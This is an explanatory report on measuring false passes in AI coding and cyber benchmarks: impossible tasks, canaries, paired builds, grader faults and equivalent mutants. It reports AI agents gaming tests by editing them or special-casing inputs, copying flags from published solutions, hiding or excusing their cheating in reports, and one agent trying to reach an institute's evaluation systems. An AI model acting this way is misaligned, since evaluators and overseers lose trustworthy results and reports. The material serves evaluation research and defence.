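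A model can make such a change badly and leave the task solvable. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested each altered SWE-bench task with two known answers, the developers' fix and an empty fix. Both should fail, so the team discarded any variant that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off variants and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks in each form. The team didn't run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench problems because they have no standard solutions.

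The prompt told agents to follow the written description, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Agents could still read and change the tests, and they could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes by any method. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case.

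Any pass on an impossible task is false, though not necessarily deliberate. When the team hid the tests, almost no agents passed, and most of those that did seemed to have written code general enough to handle unexpected tests.

Evaluators can also use these passes to test AI judges, because the correct verdict is certain. Two Claude models that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the code is more complex. Some agents had justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and a judge accepted this explanation. An evaluator relying on such a judge for solvable tasks could miss about half of the false passes.

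### Rates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 passed 49%.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench variants on newer models in November 2026:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Overall rate |
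|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Each of these passes came from a special case in the code. A single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, so the conflicting tasks could not detect the only kind of cheating these models used. Including those tasks halves the pass rate. Zhong and colleagues report the two variants separately.

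The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. When Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests, its passes on 60 one-off tasks fell from 22 to 1, and its performance on the unaltered tasks did not measurably drop. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity in GPT-5. Its rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one.

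Adding a sentence to the prompt can also raise the cheating rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. When the prompt added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, and 94% of agents in teams cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A cheating rate measured under one prompt, with one agent working alone, may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another setting.

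There is also direct evidence that the benchmark responds when a model becomes more inclined to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and its cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench variants rose from 3% to 38%.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original task was easier. Their explanation is that an agent has to understand a good deal of the code even to cheat, and on a harder task it may run out of time first.

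An evaluator who makes only the hardest tasks impossible may record few false passes because the agents never got far enough to cheat. It makes sense to also alter tasks that the agent can solve in their original form. A false-pass rate measured with a weak agent may also be too low for a stronger one, which will find more of the tasks easy.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined eight models on twenty solvable coding tasks and found that more models tended to attempt cheating on the harder ones. An agent that finds a solvable task easy has no need to cheat, whereas even the most capable agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating.

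Solvable tasks also require a judge, unlike impossible ones, because a pass may be genuine. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used judges to decide whether each final solution had exploited one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest exploitation rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%.

### Cheating on Cybench

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) also measured cheating on solvable cyber tasks, running 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench. The agents had web search, and solutions to many of these tasks are online. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. The second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not look for the flag or solution online, and the third listed prohibited actions and warned that any of them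 meant automatic failure.

This produced 1,518 runs. An AI judge read each one, and a program searched it for suspicious commands. The judge reconsidered any runs where the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues left out 23 runs in which one model had mostly stopped without doing anything.

With the baseline prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only passes with no sign of cheating. Of 210 passes, 78 involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them with no sign of cheating.

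The 26.1% probably understates what the models could do. A web search for the solution counted as cheating even if it found nothing, so a model that searched in vain and then solved the task on its own got no credit. When the prompt prohibited cheating, the average rate of clean passes rose to 36.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from 8 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks, so it probably doesn't explain a difference of 12. If this had been a dangerous capability evaluation, discarding every baseline pass flagged for cheating would have made Opus 4.8 look less than half as capable as it was. Rerunning those tasks with the shortcut closed is safer.

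Five tasks had no clean passes at baseline. They also had the five highest rates of attempted cheating, between 64% and 86% of runs, and accounted for 40 of the 78 tainted passes. A task with no clean passes at baseline may still be possible, and three of the five had clean passes under at least one of the stricter prompts. The other two, failproof and robust-cbc, had none under any prompt.

This is nearly the reverse of the ImpossibleBench pattern, possibly because the shortcuts differ. Cheating on a large coding task takes some understanding of the code, but looking up a published answer is no harder for a difficult challenge than for an easy one.

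### Why other estimates are lower

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had published a far lower figure in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman reported that agents had passed by cheating in 0.3% of the center's Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues classed 37.1% of passes as cheated, but that figure is not directly comparable because it leaves out failed runs. Cheated passes made up 78 of their 506 baseline runs, or 15.4%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

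Much of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. CAISI counted only passes that a person had confirmed came from an online solution, and found four (three by GPT-5 and one by o3). It searched old logs, mostly from models less capable than those in the 2026 study. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model had tried to guess a flag at least once, and none had succeeded. CAISI treats its figures as lower bounds. On its private version of CVE-Bench, the rate was 4.8%, because agents could produce the effect that the grader checked for without exploiting the intended flaw.

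The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber tasks, which have explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates by model: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

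Three of these models were also in the Cybench study, which makes a closer comparison possible. The figures are the share of runs with any attempt to cheat:

| Model | AISI's tasks | Cybench, no rule | Cybench, plain rule | Cybench, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

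Once the Cybench prompt includes a rule, the two sets of rates are much closer. AISI's figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 lie between the plain-rule and strict-rule rates, and its figure for GPT-5.5 is slightly above both. The Cybench rates are rough, since each comes from 23 runs and one run changes the rate by 4.3 percentage points. It is debatable whether a web search counts as cheating when the prompt doesn't forbid it. The label hardly matters for measuring capability, because a flag copied from a published solution isn't evidence of hacking skill.

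AISI's rates are lower bounds too, because its AI monitor may have missed some attempts. The institute reviews transcripts by hand as well, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

Asking a model whether it cheated does not reliably replace reading the transcript. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Ghosh got a better result on coding tasks, where the models disclosed the special case in all 55 instances when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of 52 instances.

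A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and set off a security alert when it tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. Anyone who makes a cyber task impossible on purpose should expect some agents to look for a way around it.

### Tracing where a flag came from

An evaluator can also check for evidence that the agent did the work. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode. Their system, CTF-Abacus, breaks each run into steps and identifies whether the flag first appeared in output from the target, in an outside source, or only in the model's own reasoning. It counts a run as a genuine solve if the flag came from the target after a step in which the agent actually attacked it.

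The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Milner and colleagues traced 72.9% of them to an attack the agent had carried out. For another 10.9%, the agent had derived the flag in its reasoning, and a person confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. On Cybench, this unsupported share was 31.0%.

The challenge itself had exposed the flag in 151 of the unsupported cases, while the model had remembered it or looked it up in 17, so most cases did not involve cheating in the usual sense. Exposed flags are failures of task validity, which evaluators can fix by repairing the task. One of these tasks, robust-cbc, had no clean passes in the Cybench study. All six models got its flag without performing the intended attack.

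Security researchers checked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases where it had found no demonstrated attack. By their judgment, the system wrongly withheld credit in roughly one in eight of those latter cases, so it is better used to select runs for review than to subtract passes automatically. Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, because on a very simple challenge the intended attack can look just like a shortcut.

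Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler check, classifying each flag by keywords in the command that first produced it, but this did not work. It picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those backed by an attack. The same command can be ordinary analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

### Canaries

Evaluators can use canaries to detect some shortcuts without interpreting the agent's behaviour. A canary is a hidden random value placed where an honest solver has no reason to look, such as among the grader's files. If the value appears in an agent's output, the agent has reached a part of the system that was meant to be off limits. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend canaries for every source an agent might read during a test. Developers already use them to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, by planting unique values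 in the data and later checking whether the model can reproduce them.

Cyber benchmarks especially need canaries because they measure skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the test environment has weaknesses of its own. CAISI discovered that agents had found a real Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had left accessible to them. A canary in that file could have revealed the problem before it affected any scores.

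A canary that never appears is weak evidence of honesty. The agent may have taken a different shortcut, or read the value and not repeated it. A canary on the test machine also won't reveal that an agent found a published solution online. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who give no detection rates, also suggest telling agents to cheat and checking whether any succeed within a set budget, such as $10,000.

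### What these controls can't detect

All of these methods look for false passes, so they measure specificity, and a grader that rejected everything would score perfectly on them. To check that real successes count, an evaluator also has to run the unaltered tasks. Ghosh did this for two of the three models, and Sonnet 5.5 passed 29 of 30 and Haiku 5.5 passed 57 of 60. Opus 5.5 had a low cheating rate, but it attempted only the impossible versions, so there is no evidence that the set-up would have counted its real successes.

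Closing a shortcut can also reduce honest performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored most of the honest performance while still preventing agents from cheating by changing the tests.

A false pass can hide a fault that causes missed successes. In one of the Cybench runs that Milner and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server and took the flag from a published solution. The run counted as a success, although an agent that relied only on its own skill would have failed. Ghosh found a similar fault in one of the unaltered LiveCodeBench tasks, whose test contradicted its description. Agents had passed by fitting their code to the test, but an agent that followed the description would have failed.

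## Planted bugs, repaired builds and grader failures in cyber benchmarks

Evaluators can also create a known answer by planting a vulnerability, or security flaw, in a program and seeing whether a tool or an agent finds it. If the tool or agent reports nothing, evaluators know it missed the planted flaw, whereas ordinary software may have no flaw to find.

Researchers first planted bugs on a large scale to test fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. In 2016 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published LAVA, a system that automatically added thousands of bugs to real programs and supplied a triggering input for each. The two bug-finding tools they tried found some of the bugs and missed others. For Magma (2020), Ahmad Hazimeh, Adrian Herrera and Mathias Payer put real bugs that developers had already fixed back into newer versions of the same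 software. They also added code that records when an input reaches a bug and when it triggers it, so a fuzzer can get credit for triggering a bug even if the program doesn't crash.

### Sixty-three planted vulnerabilities

The AI Cyber Challenge tested AI systems in the same way. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran this two-year competition, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to search real open-source software without human help, prove each vulnerability with an input that triggered it, and write a patch. DARPA (2024) reported the semifinal results, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives those of the final:

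| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |

The teams also supplied 11 patches for real vulnerabilities in the final.

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted vulnerabilities, then corrected the number to 63. The number found stayed at 54, so the correction raised the detection rate from 77% to 86%. The systems patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found, but DARPA in one place describes the 68% as a share of those found.

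We can't calculate such a percentage for the 18 real vulnerabilities, because nobody knows how many there were to find. Mills's error-seeding formula would put the total at 18 × 63 / 54 = 21, but it is hard to believe that only three remained undiscovered in 54 million lines of code. The planted vulnerabilities were probably easier to find than most of the real ones.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the organisers' data. The organisers had written most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand, as new variants of past ones that language models couldn't have seen in training. A few were real flaws that were found during preparation or hadn't yet been reported. To test how hard the set was, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on it under easier conditions than the teams had faced. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, 30 of the 40 in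 C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had meant some of the C vulnerabilities to be easy, because they wanted to test patching. The teams' systems improved on the fuzzer, finding 22 vulnerabilities it missed, but the 86% depends heavily on the organisers' mix of easy and hard flaws.

Some of the missed vulnerabilities had little to do with skill. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final. Another system had the second-highest score for finding vulnerabilities, 70.1 points, but scored only 14.2 for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. The organisers had held internal trials and three unscored rounds beforehand, which exposed faults in both the teams' systems and the organisers' own, but these problems still occurred in the final.

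The final also used known answers to test for false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, eight true and five false, and the systems had to classify each one.

### Running the attack on the repaired program

Even when the vulnerability is known, an evaluator has to decide whether an agent exploited it or made the program fail in some other way. A paired-build control tests for this with two builds (runnable copies) of the same software, one with the vulnerability and one in which the developers have repaired it. An attack that exploits the vulnerability should work on the first build and fail on the second.

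*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 1,507 real vulnerabilities that had been found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and since fixed by the developers. The agent gets a description of the vulnerability and the code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs the input on builds from before and after the fix. Both builds contain detectors that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory.

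| Vulnerable build | Repaired build | Verdict in CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs normally | Success: the agent reproduced the target vulnerability |
| Crashes | Crashes | Success of a different kind: the agent found a flaw that is still there after the repair |
| Runs normally | Crashes | The same |
| Runs normally | Runs normally | Failure |

CyberGym reports the two kinds of success separately. A stricter rule that counted every crash on the repaired build as a failure would reject some correct attacks, because an input that exploits the original flaw could still crash that build if the developers' repair was incomplete.

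The known solution is an input that OSS-Fuzz had already found. Before accepting a task, Wang, Shi and colleagues reran this input on the builds from before and after the repair to confirm that it reproduced the vulnerability. The input provides two known-answer controls, since it should crash the old build but not the new one. The researchers also removed tasks where the developers' notes described several fixes made at once. In those tasks, a crash that disappeared after the repair could have come from any of the flaws.

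When the agent's job is to write the repair, the known attack becomes the test, and it should fail on the agent's version of the program. But an agent can block the attack without fixing the flaw. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Northwestern University study of 112 real bugs. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the project developers' tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. One patch for a bug in the programming language PHP returned an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The patch passed all of PHP's existing tests and failed only the test written for the real fix.

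Some of the patches that failed may have been correct. Developers' tests can require details that nobody mentioned to the agent, as in SWE-bench Verified. In one case in the Northwestern study, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the test it added clashed with the developers' test file, so the benchmark scored the fix as a failure.

The AI Cyber Challenge used a stronger version of the check. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs found by all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one route to the flaw was more likely to fail. Even so, when Zhang, Park and colleagues had two coding agents patch the planted vulnerabilities, people reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks and found that some were wrong.

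### How four benchmarks decide that an attack worked

CyberGym requires only a crash, but an attacker usually wants more, such as a way to read private files or run commands. Benchmarks that test for these abilities need evidence other than a crash.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What the grader checks | How it links success to the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | Crash reports | Runs the input on the repaired build |
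| ExploitBench | Get as far as it can towards running its own code in a browser engine | Differences between builds, then random challenges | Runs the input on the repaired build at the crash stage |
| ExploitGym | Run code without permission and read a protected flag | The flag | An AI judge reads the record of the run |
| AgentCyberRange | Attack web applications and take over computers on a network | Random text from a database, or marker files on the computers | Compares the web address attacked with a reference list |

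*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives credit for partial progress on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It defines 16 capabilities in five tiers. The lowest tier requires only reaching the faulty code, and the highest requires running code of the attacker's choosing.

The grader awards the second-lowest tier if an input makes the vulnerable build behave differently from the repaired one. This check misses some real successes, because flaws in V8's compiler often make it produce wrong code without any misuse of memory. An agent can trigger such a flaw without crashing either build, so the grader detects no difference.

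For the tiers above that, the grader sets challenges, such as reading back a random number it has written somewhere in memory. The grader runs three rounds, changing the number and the memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds in all three. This stops an agent from learning an address once and copying it into the exploit. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none of them got credit.

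They acknowledge that the rule "deliberately undercredits flaky exploits". If the rounds are independent, an exploit that works 80% of the time will pass all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one that works half the time will pass 12.5% of the time. But the agent can submit as often as it likes and keeps any credit it earns. With five submissions, the exploit that works half the time has a 49% chance of credit (1 − 0.875⁵). The rule therefore undercounts less if the agent keeps trying than if it takes the first rejection as a sign that its approach is wrong.

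In the main runs, Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and none of the other eight models did so on any. Lee and Brumley take this as evidence that the benchmark didn't cause the weaker models' failures. That is a good argument for the 18, but no model fully succeeded on the other 23 in the main runs, so those runs don't show that the grader can record a full success on them.

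*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent is given an input that triggers a vulnerability and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorized code. It proves success by retrieving a random flag that it can read only by running such code. An AI judge then reads the record of the run to decide whether the agent used the intended vulnerability.

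Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but the judge counted only 157 of those runs as successes. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which the judge counted 120. In many of the rejected runs, the agent had found another flaw nearby that was easier to exploit. These runs are failures if the question is whether a model can exploit a particular vulnerability, but many are successes if the question is whether it can break into a computer. In that case, discarding them would make a dangerous model look safer. Wang, Schiller and colleagues publish both numbers and treat the gap itself as a sign of capability.

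The researchers also tested their judges on known answers. Two of them labelled 59 runs by hand and left out one that neither could decide. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all of the remaining 58. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, wrongly passing two of the 28 runs that had used the wrong flaw. For most models, people settled any disagreement between the two judges, but the Mythos Preview results relied on the Claude judge alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 26/28, would reduce Mythos Preview's 157 successes to about 152. That correction is rough because it relies on only 28 known negatives, but it suggests that the judge's errors matter much less than the choice between counting flags and counting successes.

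ExploitGym lacks a reference exploit for every task, because writing these exploits is extremely difficult and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. Together, the models solved 239 tasks, even counting some runs with a six-hour limit. Nobody knows how many of the other 659, if any, are impossible rather than just hard. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, which is 17% of the benchmark but could be a much larger share of the solvable tasks.

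*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' attacks on web applications and computer networks. The web part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. Of these, 74 are real and the researchers planted the other 36, for example by removing the WordPress code that checks which files a user may read. They put the planted flaws behind normal pages, so the agent has to explore the application before it can attack.

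The grader checks for an effect that only a real attack could produce. If the agent claims to have broken into a database, for example, the grader checks whether the attack can read a random piece of text stored there. It then compares the web address the agent attacked with the benchmark's list, so exploiting a different flaw of the same type gets no credit. As in ExploitGym, this rejects some real break-ins, because agents found flaws that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. For attacks on a network, the grader looks for marker files on each computer, including some in a place only an administrator can reach.

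CyberGym and ExploitBench run the agent's submission on copies of the program that the agent can't alter, so changes the agent made to its own machine don't affect the verdict. AgentCyberRange's network tasks can't work this way because the evidence is the state of the computers the agent attacked. CVE-Bench has the same constraint, and its history shows how such a grader can both pass failed attacks and reject successful ones.

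### Two lenient graders in CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 tasks built from critical vulnerabilities in web applications. An agent passes by achieving any one of eight goals, such as reading a secret file, changing the database, logging in as the administrator or taking the website offline. The team wrote a reference exploit for every task. Together the exploits cover all eight goals, but each achieves only one, so within a single task most of the grader's checks are never tested on an attack that should pass them.

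In 2025 the team released a second version. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two graders that had passed failed attacks. The first was meant to detect attacks that make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. It checked only that something had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly. The team discovered this in a trial run because an agent based on GPT-4o, not an especially strong model, kept passing a fairly complicated task. The second was meant to detect attacks that extract information from a database by making it pause. It looked for a pause command in the database's log and passed the agent even if the database had never run the command.

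The team blocked direct contact with the server, which affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. Agents now have to extract a particular piece of data in the database attacks, a change that affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. The team also made smaller repairs to two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and to one in which anyone could open the administrator's page without a password.

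The team had used the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find the faults. Zhu and colleagues write in the introduction to their paper on the checklist that it reduced overestimation in CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points. The detailed results later in the paper are 32.5% and 10%, so the 33 is almost certainly 32.5 rounded up.

These falls make sense only as changes in the score on the affected tasks. The stricter database check affects nine of the 40 tasks (22.5%), so it can't lower the overall pass rate by 32.5 points. The other repair affects three tasks (7.5%), so it can't lower the rate by 10. If the falls apply only to the affected tasks, the stricter check would lower the overall score by at most about 7 points (0.325 × 9/40) and the other repair by less than 1. A 7-point drop would still be large for a benchmark on which the best agents had originally scored 13%.

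Scores have risen sharply since then. *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites OpenAI's February 2026 report that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on a subset of 34 of the 40 tasks. OpenAI used version 1.0, which still had the lenient graders, so some of those passes may be false. Version 2.1 later tightened the scoring again. Uploading an arbitrary file no longer counts as a successful attack, and the agent has to run code on the server.

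### A grader that crashes during the attack

The repairs in version 2.0 dealt mainly with false passes. In September 2026 a security vendor reported a fault that causes missed successes. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes an agent that reported severe vulnerabilities on several targets where the benchmark recorded a failure. In those runs the grader had crashed before reaching a verdict, and the software that collects the results recorded the missing verdict as a failed attack.

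CVE-Bench's grader runs in the same container, or isolated software environment, as the application under attack, so an attack on the application can also disrupt the grader. The attack may leave the list of running programs in a state that crashes the grading code, or change files that one of the checks depends on, so the check never finishes. At another point, the grader waits for the application to stop, with no time limit. Bulanek reports that grading one challenge was stuck for hours.

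Bulanek confirmed the crash with a known-answer control that used no AI model. The grader correctly reported no successful attack on a fresh target, and correctly reported a success after the benchmark's published reference solution ran. Bulanek then injected a fault of the kind that an attack can leave behind and ran the grader again. The grader crashed, and the benchmark recorded a failure even though the reference solution had achieved its goal. The test of the check that never finishes used a fresh target with no successful attack on it, so it shows that the benchmark can fail to return a verdict but doesn't directly show that it can miss a success.

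This is good evidence that the fault exists, but it doesn't show how many real successes the benchmark has lost. Bulanek gives no corrected score, because that would require repairing the graders and running the agents again. The agent's own reports can't be used to count the lost successes either, because an agent can find a vulnerability without achieving one of the eight goals. On one target, the grader returned nothing in two runs where the agent had reported serious vulnerabilities. On similar targets where the grader worked, Bulanek saw the agent find a vulnerability and still be correctly marked as failing.

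Bulanek argues that the fault must lower the scores of the most capable agents, since a weak agent leaves the target undisturbed and the grader runs without crashing. This is partly right, because a crash can turn a success into a recorded failure but not the reverse. However, a clumsy attack that achieves nothing could also crash the grader, and then the recorded failure would be correct. The fault also doesn't show that CVE-Bench scores are too low overall, because the lenient graders in version 1.0 raised them.

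The post also gives the best published score as roughly 13%, which was long out of date by then. For a model that scores 90%, grader crashes can account for at most the remaining ten points. They could matter much more for a weaker model with few successes.

Bulanek founded Penetrify, which sells automated security testing, and so has a commercial interest in how benchmarks score agents that do this work. According to the post, Bulanek reported the general problem and its three causes to the benchmark's maintainers as issues 29 to 32 and submitted repairs as pull request 33. The post includes no response from the maintainers.

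The reference solution alone would not have revealed the problem, because it passes on a clean system, as it did in Bulanek's test. An agent may leave the system in a much worse state, and some CVE-Bench goals involve damaging the target. If an agent takes a website offline, the grader has to keep working in the same container as the disabled application.

Bulanek's most important repair is to record a crash separately from a failed attack, so that someone can investigate. AgentCyberRange already does something similar for the agent's side of a run, recording whether the agent finished, ran out of time or steps, or stopped because of a technical fault.

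## The equivalent-mutant problem

Most of the controls described so far use a damaged copy of something that works and expect the copy to fail. But some damage does no harm. This function adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        s = s + prices[i]
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

The variable `i` counts through the list, and the loop stops when `i` reaches the list's length. If a mutation tool replaces the `<` on line 4 with `!=`, the loop continues while `i` differs from the length. Because `i` starts at zero and rises by one each time, it always reaches the length, and the mutant stops where the original does. Both versions return the same total for any given list, so no test can kill this mutant. It is equivalent, like the `>=` version of `larger`.

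Nobody could tell this from line 4 alone. If line 6 added two instead of one, `i` would never equal the length of a list with an odd number of prices, so the same change would be a bug.

### What equivalents do to the score

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, the tests kill 70, and 10 of the 30 survivors are equivalent. Leaving out those 10 gives a score of 70/90, or 78%. If the tester doesn't recognise them as equivalent, the score is 70% and could never get above 90%, however good the tests became. If the tester excludes them but also excludes 10 real faults that the tests missed, the score is inflated to 70/80, or 87.5%.

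Equivalent mutants also make up a growing share of the survivors as tests improve, because no test can kill them. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, give an example in which only 5% of mutants are equivalent but the tests kill 80%, so a quarter of the mutants left for people to examine are equivalent.

Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. Kushigian and colleagues examined 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand and put the median at about 3%. The rate depends on how the mutants are made. At Meta, where a language model wrote them, people judged 137 of a sample of 381 to be equivalent.

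Checking by hand is slow and unreliable. The Java study took more than 160 hours, an average of five minutes per mutant, and one mutant took over an hour. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1980 study in which people judged about 80% of mutants correctly. They mistook equivalent mutants for real faults in 12% of cases and real faults for equivalent mutants in 8%.

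### Why no program can decide every case

Researchers have known since the early 1980s that the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every mutant. To see why, take any program P, ignore whatever it prints, and build a two-line program around it:

```
run P
return 0
```

Suppose a function runs a program P and then returns 0, and a mutant changes the 0 to a 1. The two versions differ if P eventually finishes, but they are equivalent if P runs forever, because then neither returns anything. A tool that could always tell whether two versions were equivalent could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

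This rules out a tool that classifies every mutant correctly, but a tool could still recognise many equivalent mutants and give no answer on the rest.

### How much the partial remedies find

The simplest remedy, used by Kintis and colleagues, is to compile the original and the mutant and compare the results. Many compilers also simplify the code, for example by deleting a calculation whose result the program never uses, so two versions that differ only in that calculation compile to identical code. If the compiled versions match, the mutant is equivalent, but it may still be equivalent if they differ. Of the mutants that people had already identified as equivalent, this method found about 30% in C programs and 54% in Java programs.

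Kushigian and colleagues got much lower figures from 19 Java projects, 3.3% with the standard compiler and 5.1% with an additional optimising program. The difference is probably largely due to the earlier study's tool, which used a rule that produces many equivalent mutants. Kushigian and colleagues then wrote ten checks for common patterns. One kind of check looks at the values a variable can take. For instance, a list's length is never negative, so changing "length equals zero" to "length is at most zero" has no effect. The checks took 325 seconds to run on all 19 projects, compared with 2,938 hours for comparing compiled code, but they found only about 29% of equivalent mutants.

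Language models can find more equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on mutants with known answers. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier on the models' internal representations of the code. The best Java results had a precision of 96% and a recall of 76%, each averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. For equivalent mutants, precision is the share of "equivalent" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of equivalent mutants found. For the model CodeT5+, the averages imply that it found 128 of the 249 equivalent mutants, or about half, with no false alarms among the other 1,401. Retraining the models themselves gave better results, while asking a model for a yes or no gave worse ones. The training and test mutants came from the same 19 programs, so results on unfamiliar code could be lower.

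Meta's ACH system asks a model for a yes or no answer on whether a mutant is equivalent to the original code. Foster and colleagues compared its answers with human judgments and found a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. Many of its misses were due to misleading comments. In 93 of the 381 sampled mutants, the model that wrote the mutant had only added a comment. One comment described a bug that skipped a check on inactive users, although no code had changed, and such comments could mislead the model that judged equivalence. Deleting the added comments and discarding any mutant that was then identical to the original raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute these results to the mutants rather than the model, because most of the mutants were either obviously equivalent or obviously different.

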